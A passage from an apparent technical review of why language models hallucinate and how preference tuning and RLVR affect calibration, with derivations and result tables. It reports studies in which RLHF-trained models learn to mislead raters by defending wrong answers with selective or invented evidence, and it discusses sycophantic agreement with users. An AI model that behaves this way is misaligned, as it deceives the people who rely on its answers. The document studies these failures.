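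In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours truth even when the text is evenly divided between right and wrong answers. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the training text, while in another the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type contained the same systematic mistake. Krestnikov then measured the right solution's share of the total probability that a model gave to it and to all the wrong solutions the error-making program could have written. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

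With random errors, the largest model in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the right solution a 59.0% share. With a systematic mistake, the share was 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Models with 26 million parameters or fewer showed no preference for the right solution in either case. In further tests on models with up to 3 billion parameters, the right solution's share fell from about 55% to 43% when the errors followed a pattern that the model could learn.

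The same experiment shows how easy it is to mistake scattered errors for a preference for truth. When Krestnikov compared each right solution only with the one wrong solution in the training text, the 86-million-parameter model ranked the right one higher 87.4% of the time. A random error could take about 12 forms on average, so the probability of being wrong was split among them and each one looked unlikely. This still helps someone who picks the most probable answer, because the true answer stands out unless people all make the same mistake.

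These models are tiny and were trained on artificial text. One type of systematic mistake was also an exception. When a false rule altered only the first multiplication in a solution, the right solution's share was 55.6%, and Krestnikov could not explain why. The safest conclusion is that pretraining has no general tendency to filter out consistent falsehoods.

### Why a calibrated model still makes errors

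A base model would produce false statements even if all its training text were true. Kalai and Vempala (2024) argue this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. If a model has never seen a person's birthday but writes birthdays as often as they appear in its training text, it will sometimes have to invent one and will be right about once in 365 attempts.

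How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing, which can be gauged with an old statistical estimate. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is roughly the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear repeatedly, so the argument gives no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

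Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument from arbitrary facts to errors in general. They divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then use the language model as a classifier that accepts a text as valid if its probability is above $1/|E|$. The test for this classifier is half valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in training, and half errors picked at random. For any language model,

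$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where the error rate is the probability that the model writes an error. The last term, $\delta$, compares the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts with how often those texts occur in training.

The proof has two cases, one for each kind of mistake the classifier can make. If it accepts an error, that error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, at least twice as much. If it rejects valid texts, their share of the test is half their share of the training data. The model must generate rejected texts as often as they occur in training, to within $\delta$. Rejected valid texts make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output, since each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the other rejected texts it generates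 must be errors.

Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small for the same reason it corrects a model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate. If the model gave the accepted texts too much total probability, scaling down all their probabilities would lower the loss. So a base model makes errors because it matches its training text, and being calibrated doesn't prevent them.

Calibrated models must make errors, but they need not make them with high confidence, so their probabilities can still help a reader spot those errors. A base model that has no information about a birthday should spread its probability over many dates, and its semantic confidence should be close to 1/365. A single reply would give a specific, fluent date with no sign of doubt, but 50 sampled replies would show almost no agreement.

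Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation between rare facts and errors. They trained simple models that predict each item only from the one before it on 10,000 entries of film data, and varied how often facts were repeated. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training data. This reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, in tests that included fine-tuned language models. The size of the effects varied from model to model, so Miao and Kearns rely on the direction of the relation rather than on the formula.

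One objection to the theory, raised in *Innovation* (2026), is that the general form of the 2024 bound no longer guarantees any errors once the training text is large enough, and that Kalai and Vempala need a further assumption about how regular the probabilities of facts are to avoid this. The 2025 version for arbitrary facts assumes that each right answer is random and independent of the others. It also subtracts a correction for sample size, which is about 0.12 with a million training examples, so a 20% share of facts seen once would guarantee only that the error rate is at least about 8%, before the smaller terms.

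The share of facts seen only once in training does not explain every common error either. Titles of articles and books tend to appear in many places, yet models have often invented references. In the revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles. They may be right, but in that case the share of facts seen once sets a minimum for one type of error and is a poor guide to the total.

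Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that never hallucinates should be poorly calibrated. This is true in their sense of "calibrated", because a model that says "I don't know" more often than its training text does will have a large $\delta$. But $\delta$ compares totals at a single threshold, so even a model that gave every text the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero. Semantic calibration instead compares confidence with accuracy. Selective answering leaves it intact for the questions the system still answers, so removing hallucinations doesn't have to make the confidence of those answers unreliable.

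### Grading that rewards guessing

Since a model can abstain, later training could in principle remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist partly because of how developers grade models. Under the usual scheme, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, and the tenth, WildBench, gave only partial credit.

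They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 70% sure should abstain.

The revised paper tests whether ordinary grading discourages a simple safeguard, which is to answer a question twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. Four models each did this for the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, judging for themselves whether their answers agreed. The table gives average scores when the prompt did not mention the grading.

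| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with one point off per error | The same with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score that penalised errors, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated how answers would be graded, the safeguard helped at every penalty level. It helped even with no penalty, because the model then chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when an error lost three or nine points, even though the prompt stated the penalty, so they would have done better by never answering.

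The experiment is good evidence that the choice of grading can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It is weaker evidence that grading is why hallucinations persist, because it didn't train any model under a different scheme. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty may still guess when no penalty is mentioned. A penalty at one threshold also doesn't reward honest probabilities the way cross-entropy does. When the threshold is 0.75, a model should answer whether its confidence is 76% or 99%, and the grading doesn't reward it for reporting which.

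## How preference tuning mixes approval into probability

Preference tuning drops the cross-entropy loss, and with it the main reason to expect honest probabilities. In RLHF, training instead maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty for leaving the reference model. For a prompt $x$, the best model $P$ is the one with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}})$$

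Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for a reply $y$, and the first term is the average reward over the replies the model writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log P - \log P_{\text{ref}}$ over the same replies. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the reward change the model more.

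### Old probability plus approval

Writing out the KL divergence turns the two terms into the average of $r - \beta \log P + \beta \log P_{\text{ref}}$, which is $-\beta$ times the average of $\log P - \log(P_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})$. The products $P_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ don't add up to 1 over all replies, but dividing each by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into probabilities. The goal then equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $P$ and these new probabilities. Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, the best model is

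$$P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms separates the parts:

$$\log P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The tuned model's log-probability for a reply is the reference model's log-probability plus a reward term for rater approval, minus a constant that is the same for every reply to the prompt. No term measures truth directly, but a reply's truth can affect the reference model's log-probability through the text that model was trained on, and the reward through the raters' choices.

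### The odds rule

The constant cancels when we compare two replies to the same prompt. To express the reward in terms of what raters chose, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ is

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal rewards give an even split, and a larger gap gives a larger majority. Solving for the gap gives $r_1 - r_2 = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$, and putting this into the formula for the tuned model gives the odds rule:

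$$\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(y_1 \mid x)}{P_{\text{tuned}}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the rule holds for both RLHF and DPO if training reaches its optimum and the data record the true share of raters who prefer each answer.

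Suppose the reference model gives "Canberra" odds of 2 to 1 over "Sydney", and $\beta$ is 0.1, so the exponent is 10. If 70% of raters prefer "Canberra", the odds rise by a factor of $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or about 4,800, to roughly 9,600 to 1. If only 45% prefer it, the factor is 0.13 and the odds fall to 0.27 to 1. The table shows the resulting probability of "Canberra", assuming these are the only two possible replies.

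| Raters who prefer "Canberra" | Probability with β = 1 | Probability with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | 3% |
| 45% | 62% | 21% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 60% | 75% | 99.1% |
| 70% | 82% | 99.99% |

A 70% majority among raters makes the tuned model overconfident. For example, a reference model might be 67% sure of its leading answer to each of many questions and right on two-thirds of them, while 70% of raters prefer that answer whether or not it is right. After tuning, the model would be 99.99% sure of each answer but still right on only two-thirds of the questions. Tuning keeps the answers in the same order, so recalibrating the scores would correct the overconfidence.

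When support for the right answer is 45%, its probability falls from 67% to 21%, and the model now favours "Sydney". No rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can undo this. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the order flips as soon as support for the right answer drops below about 48%. The threshold is lower if the reference model is more confident in the right answer. If it starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of that answer, support has to drop below 39%.

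Approval can also distort comparisons between questions, even when the model's preferred answer to each stays the same. Suppose the reference model gives its answer to one question odds of 9 to 1, with raters evenly split, and its answer to another odds of 2 to 1, with 70% of raters in favour. After tuning, the first answer still has odds of 9 to 1, but the second has odds of 9,600 to 1. A system that sends the least certain answers to a human would now send the first, although the reference model was surer of it than of the second.

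The rule applies to exact replies, whereas semantic confidence adds up many replies with the same meaning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the total for a group of replies depends on the group's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which a few very highly rated replies can dominate. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and every right reply gets a reward of 0.3, while 99% of wrong replies get 0 and 1% get 1. Right replies have the higher average reward, but the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is about 20 for them and 221 for the wrong ones, so tuning raises the odds of a wrong answer elevenfold.

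### How close real training comes

The formula describes a model that can represent any probabilities and has been trained to the optimum. Chen and colleagues measured how far real models are from this ideal by counting how often a tuned model gave the preferred answer in a pair the higher likelihood. Four open models with about 7 billion parameters did so for only 40% to 42% of pairs in one dataset, and for 53% to 54% after length normalisation, which matters because preferred answers tend to be longer. At the optimum, the figure without normalisation would have been 93% to 99% for a middling value of $\beta$.

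They also found that DPO rarely changed which of the two answers was more likely, even when the reference model's order was wrong. This limits both the harm from mistaken raters and the benefit from well-informed ones.

Even perfect training would leave some mistakes in place. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that a reference model can outweigh the raters' preferences. Suppose the reference model gives "Sydney" 1,000 times the probability of "Canberra", and 60% of raters prefer "Canberra". At $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of "Canberra" by only 58, so the optimal model still gives "Sydney" about 17 times the probability of "Canberra".

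Developers seldom know $a$ either, because most preference datasets record one rater's choice or only the majority's. A single vote for "Canberra" looks the same as unanimous support, for which the optimal odds are infinite. So the figure of 9,600 to 1 shows the direction in which training shifts the odds and how much a small majority can shift them, but it doesn't predict the odds for any particular model.

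### When approval follows truth

How closely approval follows truth depends on what raters are able to check and on what else they respond to.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used questions about long passages, each with two possible answers. Groups of readers without a time limit first determined the right answers. Other readers then had three minutes to judge a model's answer and its supporting argument. They were wrong 41% to 43% of the time before RLHF and 48% to 58% after it, depending on the reward model. Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The models were small, but the contrast between similar readers with and without a time limit shows how much raters' accuracy depends on the time they have.

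Raters without access to sources have a similar problem. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy. They collected 266 misconceptions and asked crd-workers, who could not look anything up, to choose between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive reply that agreed. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness, scoring the agreeing reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the agreeing reply scored higher 95% of the time.

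Sharma and colleagues also looked for features that predict raters' choices in 15,000 pairs of answers from a widely used Anthropic dataset. Raters were more likely to choose an answer if it was truthful, and also if it matched the user's views. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

### Confident answers

A rater who can't check a claim may judge it by its tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that people are more likely to believe an assertive statement, and may take complex language as a sign that the writer is knowledgeable. The preference data examined in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) suggest a narrower effect, a bias against hedging. Raters did not favour emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", and preferred plain statements to emphatic ones slightly more often than not. Tuning on such preferences makes a plain "Sydney"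 more probable relative to "I think it's Sydney", so the model loses a way of signalling doubt.

Reward models can be biased toward answers that state high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took answers from a standard test of reward models and appended a confidence score from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with a score of 7 to 10 over the one with 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. They also chose the worse of two different answers much more often when it had the high score and the better answer had the low one.

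By the odds rule, a model tuned on such rewards should give high confidence ratings whatever it answers. Leng and colleagues found this pattern on multiple-choice questions. Models with only supervised fine-tuning gave a range of stated confidence values, while versions further tuned with RLHF or DPO mostly gave values near the top.

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their results for Llama 3 8B are mixed. Across six datasets and two styles of prompt, the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell in nine of the 12 comparisons. On TruthfulQA with direct answers, it fell from 0.46 to 0.43 while accuracy rose from 41% to 47%. If a model's stated confidence is always 90%, its calibration improves as its accuracy rises toward 90%. Llama's stated confidence on that test hardly separated right answers from wrong ones before or after tuning, with an AUROC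 of about 0.55.

To fix this, they trained the reward model further on examples that ranked good answers with high stated confidence above the same answers with low confidence, and did the reverse for bad answers. This lowered calibration error in most tests with little loss of accuracy, which supports the view that the reward at least partly caused the problem. However, the experiment measured the confidence number that the model writes, not the likelihood of its answer. That likelihood could rise for the same reason, since rewarding confident wording makes confidently worded replies more probable.

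### Flattery, length and vagueness

Confidence is one of several features that can win approval without making an answer more accurate. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five others: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to strengthen that feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people, four open reward models and three commercial language models judged each pair of answers.

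The automated raters chose the version with the exaggerated feature more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models disagreed with the majority most often on jargon and vagueness, at over 50% of pairs. For sycophancy, people chose the flattering answer about 50% of the time. Reward models chose it at a similar rate, but the commercial judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for a reward model.

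Bharadwaj and colleagues trace part of this to the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model can learn such a preference as a general rule and apply it where people would not. The experiment used artificially rewritten answers and only 100 pairs per feature, so its exact rates matter less than the gap between people and models. "Approval" in the formula means the reward model's approval, which may differ from that of the people it is trained to imitate.

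Human data may also contain less flattery than the usual account of sycophancy suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how much the answers in three human preference datasets validated the user's claims. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating minus the share in which it was less validating, in percentage points.

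| Pairs compared | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Some of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for correctness, because agreeing with a valid claim is correct. But a reward model trained on many valid claims may still learn to reward agreement itself. Chatbot Arena stands out for favouring agreement with invalid moral claims, and its voters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes rewards more sycophantic, because people who hold a misconception will favour answers that share it. The figures fit the conjecture but don't test it, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

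### An attempt to train sycophancy directly

If training for approval can make false answers more probable, rewarding a model for agreeing with false statements should damage its calibration. Sahoo (2026) tested this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, using the open model Qwen3-8B. During training, the model gained one point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost one for contradicting it, and gained up to half a point for confident language. A control version was trained on correct answers to trivia questions instead.

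Sahoo then tested all versions on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from five school and ethics subjects, using the probabilities of the option letters. ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophantic version. The sycophantic version did not differ significantly from the original model (p = 0.38) or the control (p = 0.41), so the result gives no good evidence of the collapse in the paper's title.

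The experiment doesn't show that calibration is safe either. The penalty was $\beta = 0.1$, and the rewards for agreeing and contradicting were two points apart, so the optimal model would multiply the odds of agreeing by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Either training stopped far short of that, or what the model learned about agreeing with users did not carry over to ordinary exam questions. Sahoo favours the first explanation. Before training, the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and the training was short. A better test would measure the probabilities when a user is suggesting an answer, where the formula predicts the damage.

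### When raters know more than the model

Under the same mathematics, preference tuning can also make a model's likelihoods better evidence of correctness. If raters know something that the reference model doesn't, the approval term adds true information. Suppose the reference model favours "Sydney" by 2 to 1, and 60% of raters, having looked up the answer, prefer "Canberra". With $\beta$ at 0.1, the tuned model favours "Canberra" by 29 to 1.

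Some of the evidence fits this reply. For each of many prompts, Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it. The average reward was higher for agreement on about 30% to 40% of prompts, and correction did at least as well on the rest. They then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. Leng and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons, although some of that gain may come from following instructions better.

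Whether the reply succeeds depends on the question the model is asked. Raters can help most when the model is unsure and they have time, sources or expertise. They help least with obscure facts that the model saw in training but they have never encountered, and they do harm when a misconception is more common among them than in the model's training text.

Preference tuning can give approval the wrong weight even when raters are well informed. Bayes' theorem also multiplies odds by a factor, so we can ask what evidence would justify the factor in the odds rule. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a 70% majority, that factor would be justified if ten independent raters, each right 70% of the time, all chose "Canberra". If seven chose "Canberra" and three chose "Sydney", three votes on each side would cancel, leaving a factor of $(0.7/0.3)^4$, or about 30. The odds should then rise from 2 to 1 to about 59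 to 1, a probability of 98%, but the odds rule raises them to 9,600 to 1. Developers choose $\beta$ to limit how far the model drifts, not to match how much their raters know, so good preference data should improve the ranking of answers more reliably than their calibration.

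## How well calibrated models are after preference tuning

If preference tuning exaggerates a model's confidence but preserves the ranking of its answers, simple rescaling should restore its calibration. Kadavath and colleagues tried this in 2022 on models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models were badly miscalibrated, but dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

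This method is called temperature scaling, and the divisor is called the temperature. With two possible answers, a temperature of $T$ turns odds of $o$ into $o^{1/T}$. Under the odds rule, "Canberra" had odds of 9,600 to 1 when 70% of raters preferred it. At a temperature of 2.5, these become 39 to 1, a probability of 97.5%. The more probable answer remains more probable at any temperature.

The odds rule also shows when a single temperature can undo tuning completely. In logarithms, it is

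$$\log o_{\text{tuned}} = \log o_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A temperature of 2.5 recovers the reference model's exact odds if the last term is always 1.5 times $\log o_{\text{ref}}$. This requires raters to prefer the answers the model already favoured, and by larger majorities where the model was surer. If raters also reward tone or length, different questions need different corrections. One temperature worked on all three tests, which suggests that RLHF mostly amplified leanings these models already had. Kadavath and colleagues called these tests a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could correct.

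OpenAI credited post-training with making GPT-4 more factual in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), but later researchers often cite the report as evidence that such training harms calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, for example, cite it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Calibration varied greatly between models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers that GPT-3.5 gave the same probability were right 55% of the time.

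### Six models before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the probabilities of the option letters to compare the pretrained and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested each tuned model twice, first with the same bare prompt as the base model and then with the chat template added. The template consists of the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

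| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
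| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. The average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models with the bare prompt, and 0.220 with the template. The template therefore accounts for about a sixth of the total increase.

Some of these models had almost stopped expressing doubt. A model that is right 58% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 has an ECE of 0.42, which is what Gemma 3 4B scored. If the two Qwen3 models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 97%, although one was right 73% of the time and the other 83%. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but values this high make sense only for the chosen option.)

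The comparison covers all training after pretraining, so it can't show how much of the harm came from preference tuning. Supervised fine-tuning came first, and the Qwen3 models also went through reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral 7B that do separate the stages. The clear damage to calibration came with DPO, but all three versions share one base model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also used ECE and the Brier score, neither of which isolates how well probabilities separate correct answers from wrong ones, so the tuned models' probabilities may still rank answers well.

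The calibration of P(True) worsened similarly after tuning. Its average ECE rose from 0.10 for the base models to 0.27 for the tuned ones, and was 0.29 with the template. The template lowered the error for three models and raised it for the other three.

The finding that P(True) is higher for answers placed in the model's turn also comes from tests on MMLU. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options in the model's turn, including options the model would not have chosen. Since only one option is right, the model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Across P(True) and two ways of asking for confidence in words, the average total was 198% to 315% when the options were in the model's turn and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's.

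P(True) was also higher on open-ended questions when the answer appeared in the model's turn rather than the user's, by 0.20 on GSM8K, 0.09 on TruthfulQA and 0.08 on a version of MMLU without listed options. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the gap on ordinary MMLU was 0.08. Sycophancy would produce the opposite result, because a model inclined to agree with users should be more confident in their answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model in effect treats having given an answer as a reason to trust it.

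### One model trained in three ways

A fairer test of training methods starts from one model and uses the same data for each. Xie, Liu and Yao did this in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), training copies of the tuned version of Qwen3 4B, one by supervised fine-tuning, one by DPO and one by GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for RLVR. In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average.

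The table averages results from seven tasks. Four of them came with listed answers, and the confidence score was the probability of the chosen answer divided by the total probability of all the listed answers. The other three covered mathematics and trivia, and for these the score was a form of P(True). The prompt asked whether the model's answer was correct, and the score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

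| Version of Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO make confidence less reliable, but the models trained with each method had a lower ECE than the starting model. They attribute the drop to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence when confidence is close to 1. The starting model had already been through GRPO, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a first round of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning improved the confidence scores far more than the alternatives did. It raised AUROC on all seven tasks, so it improved the ranking of answers as well as the size of the probabilities.

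The DPO result is weak evidence about the effect of tuning on human preferences, because the experiment used none. The chosen answer in each pair was the training answer from the supervised run. The rejected answer was a randomly picked wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia questions, an empty reply. Training a model to prefer a right solution to an empty reply doesn't teach it to tell a right solution from a plausible wrong one. On GSM8K, AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The pairs also contained no disagreement, and the odds rule gives infinite odds when support is unanimous, so the experiment tested DPO's loss in a setting where the optimum is certainty.

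Confidence scores that look useless can still contain information about accuracy. Xie and colleagues sorted the starting model's answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, into ten equal groups by confidence. Average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the groups, but accuracy across those nine rose steadily from 65% to 99.7%. The differences in confidence that ranked the answers were too small to show at three decimal places, but a remapping fitted to labelled answers could convert the scores into usable probabilities.

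On trivia questions, the starting model's confidence jumped from 0.23 to 0.98 between two neighbouring groups whose accuracies were 24% and 34%. After supervised fine-tuning, groups with accuracies of 23%, 44% and 64% had average confidences of 0.31, 0.46 and 0.64.

### When a program checks the answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the last stage of training for many current models, removes raters' approval from the reward. But it rewards accuracy, which, unlike a proper loss, favours complete confidence in the likeliest answer. If a model can't tell apart a group of questions, and one answer is right for 60% of them and another for the other 40%, it gets the most reward by always giving the first answer.

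The penalty for diverging from the reference model could limit this, but developers often make it very small. In this example the two answers differ by 0.2 in average reward, so the optimal model multiplies the odds of the first by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. Xie and colleagues used a β of 0.001 for GRPO, which gives $e^{200}$, or about $7 \times 10^{86}$. Real training stops far short of that, but the reward gives the model no incentive to keep the first answer's probability at 60%.

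Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with GRPO and tracked its average confidence, calculated from the likelihood of the response. Confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. The table gives averages over five sets of competition-style problems.

| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
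| Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |

ECE improved because the model got more questions right. Ma and colleagues therefore added a measure of overconfidence that counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, and this measure got worse. Under the paper's formula, overconfidence is one part of ECE and can't exceed it, but the published values do, so they are probably averages over the overconfident answers alone. If so, the total error shrank while the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew among the answers that were still overconfident.

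The fall in AUROC matters more to whether likelihoods are evidence of correctness, because rescaling can't reverse it. But Ma and colleagues found that GRPO raised AUROC on three sets of programming problems, for example from 0.659 to 0.788 on one version of LiveCodeBench. Reinforcement learning with checked answers can therefore make a model's likelihoods better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, depending on the task.

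A system that samples many solutions to a question and picks one needs to rank them. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, measured this ranking directly for two Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They scored solutions by perplexity, the inverse of the length-normalised likelihood. They avoided ECE because perplexity doesn't estimate the probability of being right, so there is no reason for it to match that probability. The same objection applies to Ma and colleagues' ECE values, but not to their AUROC.

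As GRPO raised accuracy, the models' likelihoods got steadily worse at ranking right solutions above wrong ones for the same question. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the AUROC after GRPO was 0.63 for the smaller model and 0.54 for the larger one. An AUROC of 0.54 means that the larger model gave the right solution a higher probability than the wrong one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

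Wang and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's training signal, which, in simplified form, increases the average gap in length-normalised log-probability between right and wrong responses. Increasing a gap by 0.1 counts the same whether the right response was already more likely or less likely than the wrong one. Training can therefore make progress by widening the gap in pairs that are already ordered correctly, while leaving pairs in the wrong order unchanged.

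Their alternative uses the loss $\log(1 + e^{-t/\tau})$, where $t$ is the right response's length-normalised log-probability minus the wrong response's, and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.5 for the larger model. This loss gives more weight to pairs in which the wrong response is more likely. With $\tau = 0.5$, a pair with $t = -0.5$ gets 2.7 times the weight of a pair with $t = 0.5$. AUROC on the 2025 AIME problems was 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.79 for the larger, and accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. The method adds information about correctness by using checked answers to reorder responses. The tests covered only mathematics and two models from one family, but they show that RLVR doesn't have to damage the ranking.

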